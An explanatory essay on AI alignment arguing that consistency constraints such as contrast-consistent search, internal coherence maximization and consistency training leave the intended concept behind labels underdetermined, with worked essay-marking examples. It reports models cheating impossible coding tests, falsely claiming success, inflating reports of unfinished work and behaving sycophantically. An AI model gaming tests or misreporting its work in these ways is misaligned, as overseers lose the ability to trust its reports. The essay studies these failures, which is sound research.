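# Why consistency constraints underdetermine the intended concept behind labels

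## Labels, the intended concept and the argument from consistency

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples that people have labelled. For instance, someone marks a few thousand emails as spam or not spam, and the system looks for a rule that reproduces those labels and also works on new emails. The person labelling usually has some property in mind, the intended concept, and the labels stand in for it. If the person makes mistakes, a system that reproduces every label has learned something other than the intended concept.

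Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, worry about this mostly for tasks that humans judge poorly. One family of proposals tries to rely less on labels by using the fact that true answers are consistent with each other. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false. A developer might be able to require only that a system's answers be consistent, without saying which of them are right. This would work if only the intended concept met the requirement, which is the harder part to establish.

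### A marker who is fond of good prose

Suppose a supervisor marks essays "good" or "not good", and by "good" she means that the argument is sound. But she reads fast, so she also marks essays with unsound arguments "good" if the prose is polished. Suppose too that essays differ only in whether the argument is sound or unsound, the prose is polished or rough, and the essay is long or short, which gives eight types.

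| Argument | Prose | Length | Intended concept | Her actual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | polished | long | good | good |
| sound | polished | short | good | good |
| sound | rough | long | good | good |
| sound | rough | short | good | good |
| unsound | polished | long | not good | good |
| unsound | polished | short | not good | good |
| unsound | rough | long | not good | not good |
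| unsound | rough | short | not good | not good |

The last column follows a simple rule, "sound or polished". This is the labeller's rule, which predicts what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. It differs from the intended concept on two of the eight types, the polished but unsound essays. Length affects neither the labeller's rule nor the intended concept. The example includes length because real inputs have many properties that are irrelevant to the task, and a system can learn to rely on those too.

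The supervisor's labels are biased, meaning that their errors follow a pattern, so collecting more labels does not average the errors away. If a tired marker instead flips one verdict in ten at random, the majority of eleven independent verdicts on the same essay is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The supervisor labels a polished but unsound essay "good" all eleven times, so taking the majority of her verdicts does not correct the error.

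A larger dataset makes the problem worse. Let *q* be the share of essays that are polished but unsound. Over *n* labels, the intended concept disagrees with about *qn* of them, while the labeller's rule matches them all. If the eight types are equally common, *q* is a quarter, and the intended concept disagrees with about 250 of every thousand labels. Training lowers the loss, a score that counts these mismatches, so each new batch of labels increases the advantage of the labeller's rule over the intended concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, expresses the same problem as a margin of error. A learner that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because the sample then probably contains no errors, but few human markers are that accurate.

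Matching a human's free-text answers well takes a fairly good model of how the human thinks, even when the answers contain no mistakes. As *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out, a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the system must pick the wording this human would use.

The obvious repair is to throw out the bad labels, and Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about it. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, so that she withholds judgement in doubtful cases. Suppose this works perfectly on the essays. The critic warns the supervisor about polish, and she declines to mark the two types she would have got wrong. The labels on the remaining six types are all correct, but "sound" and "sound or polished"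 both fit them. Which rule the system learns then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. They consider this tie a more fundamental obstacle than the errors.

For essays, we can easily solve this problem by having a careful logician label a few dozen that are polished but unsound. It is less clear what to do when no such logician is available.

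### Tasks that people judge badly

Essays are relatively easy to supervise. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count ordinary writing among the tasks for which humans can give a reliable training signal. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding how much a set of experiments, many of them sharing the same assumptions, tells us about whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. The essay example is useful because we can fill in both of its last two columns, whereas nobody can fill in the column for the intended concept for the tasks in that paper.

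Bowkis and colleagues cite errors from current systems, including convincing but false mathematical proofs and inflated reports of unfinished work. On coding tasks that developers had made impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Because the testers knew in advance that no honest solution existed, these figures measure how often the behaviour occurs but are little guide to how often a reviewer would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as the work gets harder to verify, partly because training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. In the essay example, if a system writes the essays, training rewards the mark "good", and polish is easier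 to achieve than soundness, then polished but unsound essays become more common and the share *q* no longer stays fixed at a quarter.

Agreement among labels also doesn't show that they are right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a paper on getting models to label data without human help, had five annotators work on a task at which language models are far better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test examples, and a search for inconsistencies would have found none of the errors.

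### Reporting an answer and predicting one

In the Alignment Research Center's report, Christiano and colleagues describe the gap between the concept and the labeller's rule in a second way, in terms of how a system arrives at its answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" and can use everything the predictor has computed. Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answer.

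At least two reporters do well on those scenes. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's representation of events. If the predictor represents what occupies each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into a human category such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator ignores nearly all of that representation and infers from the footage and actions what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect: the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training scenes make any mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator.

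For the essays, a direct translator would report whether the argument holds, if the system has worked that out, while a human simulator would predict what the supervisor will write at the bottom of the page.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a "human simulator" as a reporter that reasons its own way to an answer, much as a person would, when it could have read the answer off the predictor. It therefore does well on questions people can answer and gains nothing from the predictor on the rest. The name tends to mislead people because it suggests a system that is out to please its audience, a reading the post objects to. The distinction is about how the reporter gets its answers, so a reporter could be a human simulator without having a motive. The post does allow that a system is more likely to learn to predict what humans think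 when the training data shows more human bias.

With language models, the usual stand-in for a reporter is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers loosely call whatever property of the text this value tracks a feature of the model. They ordinarily train probes on labels, though, so a probe that learns from the supervisor's labels has the same problem as any other learner.

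### The argument

A consistency constraint is a requirement on how the answers to several inputs relate to one another, stated without saying which answer is correct. Take a yes-no question and let *p*(yes) and *p*(no) be the probabilities a system gives to the two answers. Then

*p*(yes) + *p*(no) = 1

is a consistency constraint, and anyone can check it without knowing the answer to the question. Here is another, for the essays: if someone pads a short essay with harmless sentences in the same style, the long version must get the same verdict as the short one. The supervisor can insist on this even if she has no idea whether the essay is any good. That is the attraction of the approach for tasks where people judge single cases badly, since they may still see clearly how two cases ought to relate.

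The reasoning behind the proposal, which one might call the argument from consistency, then goes as follows.

1. The intended concept satisfies the constraints.
2. No other feature available to the system satisfies them, or very few do.
3. The learning method finds a feature that satisfies them.
4. So the learning method finds the intended concept.

The argument from consistency also has an unstated condition, that the intended concept is among the features available. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) make this condition explicit in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the best-known version of the argument. They assume that someone with the correct labels could train a small, accurate probe on the model's activations. If a model doesn't represent whether a given argument is sound, no constraint will extract that information from it.

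The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A rival feature is a property other than the intended concept that satisfies the same constraints, and the premise amounts to the claim that rivals are absent or rare. That claim isn't obviously true. Under the padding check, for example, polish is a rival to soundness, because adding harmless sentences in the same style changes neither the soundness of an essay nor its polish.

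Burns and colleagues start from two ways that labels fail. A model trained to imitate people picks up their misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can produce errors the raters don't see. Larger models probably won't fix this, they add, because the fault lies in the training objective, and the model may already be able to get the answer right. They therefore propose looking for truth in the model's activations, where it may be represented because it is useful for many tasks. They expect rivals to be rare because truth has a structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share: a clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer.

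This argument is intuitively appealing. For example, a language model given the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" may well represent that each is in English, or that each mentions an animal. A probe that tracked either feature would give both texts a value near 1, breaking the rule that the two values sum to 1. Unlike most of what a network represents about a sentence, truth flips between the two texts. The last word also flips. Burns and colleagues noticed this, and they subtract the average difference between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts before they start their search.

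Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on this requirement without labels, and on average it was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. That is decent evidence that the search finds something close to truth on the questions they used, but it is weaker evidence for premise 2, because those questions came from standard datasets to which people already had the answers. On such questions, "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" nearly coincide, so a probe for either would have scored well. The paper offers no proof of the premise, which rests on a judgement of what is likely. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, has suggested elsewhere that the remaining rivals would be few enough to list and tell apart.

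### Where the objections attach

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, restate the argument in much this form and then dispute two of its premises. Against premise 2, they give a proof that arbitrary features satisfy the constraint Burns and colleagues used. Other objections to the same premise concern answers that pass the checks but track nothing, or that track something other than the intended concept, such as the beliefs of a character the model is simulating. The Alignment Research Center had suspected a similar problem a year before Burns and colleagues' method existed. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for inconsistent answers across different inputs. They guessed that a bad reporter could always be made to look consistent, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but they described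 their reasoning as "very far from watertight".

Premise 3 can fail even where premise 2 holds. A method might settle on a feature mainly because it stands out in the activations, with little influence from the constraints, as Farquhar and colleagues report from their experiments. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a wider set of methods, most of which labelled by the most salient feature even when the prompt asked for a different one. A better search procedure might rescue premise 3, but it can't help with premise 2, because if many features satisfy the constraints equally well, the constraints give even a perfect search no basis for choosing among them.

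Premise 1 gets less attention, but it depends on somebody choosing the right constraints. The padding check is right only if length is irrelevant to what the supervisor means by "good", and a supervisor who valued concision would reject it. We therefore need some knowledge of the intended concept to know that it passes a check. There is also a tension between premises 1 and 2, because each added check may rule out a few more rivals but is also another condition the intended concept has to meet.

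Finally, the conclusion does not follow if premise 2 holds only in its weaker form, where very few features pass instead of exactly one. Something else is then needed to select among them. The natural candidate is a handful of labels, but those come from the supervisor who approves polished essays.

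## Consistency constraints: logical, predictive and invariance-based

A supervisor who distrusts her own verdicts can still require a system's verdicts to be consistent with one another. A logical constraint rules out calling the same essay both good and not good. A predictive constraint requires that someone who has seen most of the verdicts could guess the rest. An invariance constraint, such as the padding check, requires a verdict to stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

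Researchers have built a working method on each kind of constraint, and some of the results are nearly as good as training on correct labels. These results need careful interpretation because the constraint is only one of several parts of each method.

### Contrast-consistent search: one question, two answers

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free method from Burns and colleagues, relies on a logical constraint. It trains a probe and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

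The experimenter writes each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts are a contrast pair, like the earlier pair about whether cats are mammals. Other opposites also work. For example, a film review might be followed by "Positive" or "Negative". The model processes both texts, and the experimenter records its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each.

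Normalisation then removes the effect of the different endings. As an unrealistically simple example, suppose the activations for each text are a single number and there are only two questions.

| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text, normalised | "No" text, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 6 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 4 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

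The raw number is above 3 for every "Yes" text and below 3 for every "No" text. A probe with its threshold at 3 would give opposite values to the two halves of each pair, but those values would be based only on the last word, and it would answer "yes" to everything. CCS subtracts the "Yes" average from the number for each "Yes" text and the "No" average from the number for each "No" text. In this example, that leaves +1 for the true texts and −1 for the false ones.

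Real activations contain thousands of numbers and are much less tidy. The subtraction removes only what the "Yes" texts share with each other and what the "No" texts share with each other. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difference in endings as the most salient feature of the pairs and points out that the next most salient feature need not be knowledge.

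The probe then computes

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of normalised activations, *θ* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Write *p*(yes) for the output on the "Yes" text and *p*(no) for the output on the "No" text. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

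consistency loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total for this question is 0.10. Here is how some other outputs would do:

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
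|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows why the loss has two terms. A probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the confidence loss to zero by outputting 0 for everything. CCS averages the sum of the two terms over all the questions, trains the probe ten times, and keeps the run with the lowest loss.

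To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). For the cats this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which is above 0.5, so the predicted answer is "yes".

This last step assumes that a high output means "true", which the loss doesn't establish. The first two rows of the table have the same total because both terms stay the same when the two outputs are swapped. A probe that gives high values to false texts can therefore achieve the same loss as one that gives high values to true texts. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both readings against the correct answers and report the better one. This choice takes only one bit of information per test set from the labels.

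They also suggest a way to get this bit without labels, which could work in principle if the model can handle conjunctions. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" in opposite groups. One of the statements must be true and the other false, so "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

CCS requires one confident high value and one confident low value in each contrast pair, but it doesn't specify which text gets the high one. The loss also doesn't relate the answers to different questions. They are connected only because the same weighted sum has to produce them all, and Farquhar and colleagues later proved that this guarantees little.

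CCS does fairly well. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with the correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same datasets. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, so it can't have been relying on a quirk of those reviews.

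"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests CCS on prompts that start with a series of absurdly wrong answers. For one model, UnifiedQA, these prompts cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect, so the odd prompt may have just confused the model. The result is therefore not clear evidence that CCS finds what a model represents as true even when its output is false.

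The same paper includes a simpler method with no consistency or confidence loss. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This method was 70.1% accurate, about one point below CCS. Taking differences within pairs builds in some of the opposition between "Yes" and "No", so the method isn't wholly free of the constraint. Still, most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from how the pairs are constructed and from truth being prominent in these activations, rather than from its loss. We learn much less about whether the CCS loss would have excluded an equally prominent rival feature.

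### Internal coherence maximization: labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, works with labels instead of activations. Given a set of unlabelled claims, it looks for True and False labels such that a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. A pretrained model is one that has been trained to predict text but hasn't yet been turned into an assistant.

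ICM gives each set of labelled claims *D* a score:

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

The first part, *P*(*D*), is called mutual predictability. To compute it, the experimenter takes each claim in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to that claim's label. *P*(*D*) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The second part, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions between pairs of labels. The rules are simple: two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and response A can't be better than response B while B is also better than A. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

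The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

The contradiction rule requires one True and one False in each opposing pair, which allows four labellings. Two of them are mixed, for example favouring both honesty and hacked tests, and a model would predict each of their labels poorly from the other three. If it gives each label a probability of 0.6 and *α* is 50, the researchers' starting value, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.6, or about −102. For the unmixed labelling False, True, False, True, the probabilities might all be 0.9, which would raise the score to about −21.

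The remaining labelling, True, False, True, False, is just as consistent but has every label reversed. CCS could not reject it, but ICM can because it uses the meaning of the labels as well as their form. Its labels are ordinary words attached to claims about harmlessness, and the model has learned from its training text what "True" and "harmless" usually mean.

A dataset of two thousand claims has too many possible labellings to score them all. ICM therefore uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

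1. Label a few claims at random (eight works well) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those that have a logical connection to claims already in the set. It can also be a claim that already has a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, go through the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
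5. Keep the change if the overall score goes up. If the score falls by some amount *d*, keep the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

For example, the search accepts a fall of 5 points about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

Step 4 is necessary even though the score already penalises contradictions, because the researchers found that many survived without it. The weighting probably explains this. A contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, since each pair is counted in both orders, and with *α* at 50, a rise of 0.04 in the total log probability offsets this.

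The search produced a labelled dataset, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model on it. They tested the result on solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), comparisons of chatbot responses (Alpaca), and pairs of blog posts where the task is to tell which one a man wrote. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the maths and the 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

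| Task | Fine-tuned on reference labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

The reference labels are correct except for Alpaca, where each comes from a single human annotator and the test answers come from a majority vote of four. ICM comes within about a point of training on correct labels, and it beats individual annotators on a task where people often disagree.

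The team also used ICM to help train chatbots. In an early summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant built from the Haiku 3.5 base model outperformed a similar one trained with human labels. The later experiment used the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants performed equally well on average. The ICM version was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

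The reward models, which score responses during this training, show a clearer difference. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than one trained on ICM's labels. The model trained on human labels reached 66% on two difficult test sets, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. At least on those sets, the human labels contained information that ICM had not elicited from the model.

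ICM requires that the labels avoid the listed contradictions and that the model can predict each label from the others, but it doesn't specify which concept should make them predictable. In the essay example, a full set of verdicts based on polish would score well if the model recognises polish as easily as soundness. The researchers know about this limit and built a task about poems on which ICM did no better than chance.

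*Unsupervised Elicitation* also tests the search without contradiction checks. Results got only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search nearly always collapsed. The researchers conclude that mutual predictability matters most for accuracy and that the checks mainly prevent collapse.

In the other test, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially worse with these labels than with ICM's. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors follow a pattern, as the supervisor's do, but the pattern comes from the model.

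So ICM's success is good evidence that pretrained models have usable concepts of mathematical correctness, truth on familiar questions, and what people find helpful, and that these concepts are easy to elicit. It is weaker evidence that coherence is what selects them.

### Getting most of the way without the search

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines roughly that weaker claim by testing simple methods that use only some of ICM's components.

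The two most useful components were bootstrapping and enforcing logical consistency. Bootstrapping feeds a model's answers back to it as examples, without using a score or annealing. The model first labels some claims with no examples. The prompt for the next batch includes eight of those answers as examples, and answers from that batch then go into a longer prompt. After each round, the experimenter can also enforce consistency. For instance, if the model accepts both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", the experimenter keeps the one the model was more confident about.

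With both components, this method closed 83–100% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The fine-tuning version closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. These results are similar to ICM's.

Putting examples with random labels in the prompt also closed 53–93% of the gap. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so these examples can help only by making the task and the answer format clearer to the model. Much of the improvement over direct questioning therefore doesn't require coherent labels.

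This means nobody has to optimise for mutual predictability directly to get this level of accuracy on these datasets. Mutual predictability may still be useful, though. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping probably increases it indirectly, since the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones.

Bootstrapping also needs much less compute. ICM recomputes predictions for the whole labelled set each time it considers a label, so its compute grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

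One weakness of the comparison with ICM is that it uses the accuracies from the original paper. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. They confirmed their settings with the original team, and other researchers told them of similar problems. One could stop the search near peak accuracy, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which an unsupervised method isn't supposed to have.

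They also found a problem with the consistency check on TruthfulQA. The published rule was that two different answers can't both be true. In the data, however, two answers to the same question counted as consistent if they were given the same label when their correct labels matched and different labels when their correct labels differed.

For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The benchmark marks all four false, so the check required all four to get the same label. A model that confidently labels London false then labels the other three correctly, even if it has no information about them. A consistency constraint is supposed to relate answers without indicating which are correct. Someone had to know the correct answers to write this one, even though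 it never names them. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore less impressive than it looks, and so are the bootstrapping results, because Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule for comparison.

Finally, the match with correct labels did not last when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around ten percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods they tried didn't improve at all, and the rest improved by less. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while unsupervised methods can only bring out what it already has.

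They see no strong reason to expect these methods to extract superhuman knowledge from a very powerful model, since people may hold beliefs that are consistent and prominent but wrong. Every result here also depends on favourable conditions: roughly balanced training sets, an objective answer to each question, and no common feature more prominent than the truth. The supervisor's essays would probably not meet the last condition.

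### Consistency training: the same answer under pressure

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used an invariance constraint like the padding check to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, they pair a "clean" prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", with a "wrapped" prompt that adds pressure, such as "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" They train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as if it were the clean one.

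They try this in two ways. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's output. Before training begins, the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers save its answer, say "4". They then fine-tune the model to give that saved answer to the wrapped prompt. The loss is

−log *P*("4" | wrapped prompt)

so if the model gives "4" a probability of only 0.2 under pressure, the loss is about 1.6, and it falls to about 0.1 once that probability reaches 0.9. The target comes from the model itself, and nobody has to write out a correct answer.

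Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce activations on the wrapped prompt similar to those the original model produces on the clean prompt. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations across all layers. ACT compares activations only at the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every token position had led to erratic behaviour.

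Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching the activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped prompts but overwrote its activations throughout the prompt with those from the clean prompts. It then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. In the other 14% of cases, the model either made a factual error or could still pick up the suggestion while writing its response.

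For the main experiment, they trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with and without a wrong suggestion. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of the time the model avoided the wrong suggestion, and the last three show its percentage accuracy on the questions without a suggestion.

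| Model | Avoids suggestion: untrained | BCT | ACT | Plain accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

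On the four Gemma models, both methods increased resistance by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, usually with little loss of plain accuracy. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two work equally well against sycophancy, which seems right for Gemma. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, BCT gained about three points, while ACT gained less than one, which is within the margin of error, and plain accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

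BCT and ACT also change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though it made the responses more alike. ACT brought the activations together but hardly reduced BCT's loss. So even when a model has become less sycophantic, we can't tell from its behaviour what has changed inside it.

BCT requires the response under pressure to match the response the model originally gave without pressure, and ACT requires the same of the activations. Neither constrains what the unpressured response should be. If a model answers "5" to "What is 2+2?" without pressure, BCT trains it to answer "5" under pressure too. Irpan and colleagues note that, unlike an earlier method, theirs also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. The sycophancy score doesn't penalise these errors either, because it measures only how often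 the model picks the answer the user suggested. After BCT, Gemma 2 2B still got about 38% of the unpressured questions wrong.

The sycophancy results therefore show that these models could often give a better answer, that a remark from the user led them to give a worse one, and that training can largely undo this effect. The results can't show that the answer given without the remark was the intended one. Researchers also have to decide whether the remark is irrelevant, which is easy for arithmetic but may be harder when the user has information the model lacks.

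In a blog post, Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be less about saying the right thing in each situation than about saying the same thing in all of them. This is plausible for sycophancy on exam questions, because a capable model mostly answers correctly when asked plainly. But the approach relies on the model behaving well on clean prompts, and they acknowledge that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. When they applied it to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, they kept only the requests that the model refused when asked plainly, which required deciding in advance that refusing was correct.

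Later work suggests the risk is real. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani found that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for self-consistency, cites the same work as showing that the training can amplify sycophancy itself, at least in models set up for controlled experiments.

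## Underdetermination: how many answers pass every check

Premise 2 of the argument from consistency is that very few features, perhaps only one, satisfy the constraints. For a small enough set of questions, we can test this by counting the features that do.

A list of *n* yes-no questions can be answered in 2ⁿ ways, and a constraint rules some of these out. The constraints determine the intended concept on these questions only if exactly one set of answers is left. If *k* sets are left, someone still has to supply log₂ *k* bits of information to choose among them, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

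### Eight coherent descriptions of one essay

Suppose the supervisor considers three statements about a single essay: the argument is sound, the prose is polished, and the essay is long. Each can be true or false independently of the others, which gives the eight types of essay from before.

Combining or negating these three statements with "and", "or" and "not" gives many others, such as "sound or polished" or "long but not sound". If we ignore differences of wording, a proposition is a list of the types it is true of. Eight types therefore give 2⁸ = 256 distinct propositions, which form 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation.

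Now let a system label each proposition true or false. Here is how many complete sets of labels pass, depending on what the supervisor requires:

| Requirement | Sets of labels left | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2²⁵⁶ | 256 |
| A proposition and its negation get opposite labels | 2¹²⁸ | 128 |
| Full logical consistency | 8 | 3 |
| Full logical consistency, plus correct labels for prose and length | 2 | 1 |

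Negation-consistency is weak because it lets the system choose freely within each of the 128 pairs. For example, the system could label "sound" true, "polished" true, and "sound and polished" false.

Full consistency is a much stronger constraint. Eight of the 256 propositions describe a type of essay completely, for example "sound, polished and not long". A fully consistent system must label exactly one of these eight true, and the other 255 labels then follow logically. So there are eight consistent sets of labels, one for each type of essay.

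The checks reduce the unknown bits from 256 to 3, but those three cover everything there was to find out about this essay: whether the argument is sound, whether the prose is polished, and whether the essay is long. The supervisor can see the polish and the length for herself, which leaves two coherent sets of labels that differ over soundness, the one thing she needed help with.

Adding more compound statements doesn't change this. With *n* independent statements there are always 2ⁿ coherent sets of labels, so consistency leaves *n* bits undetermined.

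### Rankings

Comparisons work similarly. Five essays form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts about which essay in each pair is better. Suppose the supervisor requires transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Only the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sets that correspond to a ranking from best to worst pass, so the check rejects about 88% of the possibilities.

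Ten essays form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion sets of verdicts. Only about one in ten million of these sets is transitive, but that still leaves 3,628,800 rankings. As the number of essays grows, more sets of verdicts pass the transitivity check, even though a random set is less likely to pass.

If a system's 45 verdicts are transitive, the supervisor has strong evidence that the system is ranking the essays by some property. That property could be soundness, polish or length, and the system could be ranking the essays from worst to best.

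### Spreading information from a few labels

Coherence is much more useful once some correct labels are available. In the essay example, correct labels on the three basic statements determine the other 253. In the ranking of five, correct verdicts on the four pairs of neighbours (first against second, second against third, and so on) determine the other six. Coherence extends these labels to other questions, but someone has to supply them first.

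Enforcing consistency also spreads mistakes. Suppose the supervisor labels prose and length correctly but wrongly calls the argument sound. The system now has a coherent description of the wrong type of essay. A proposition keeps its correct label only if it is true of both types or false of both, which holds for half of the 256 propositions. The other 128 are now labeled incorrectly, and no consistency check will find any of these errors.

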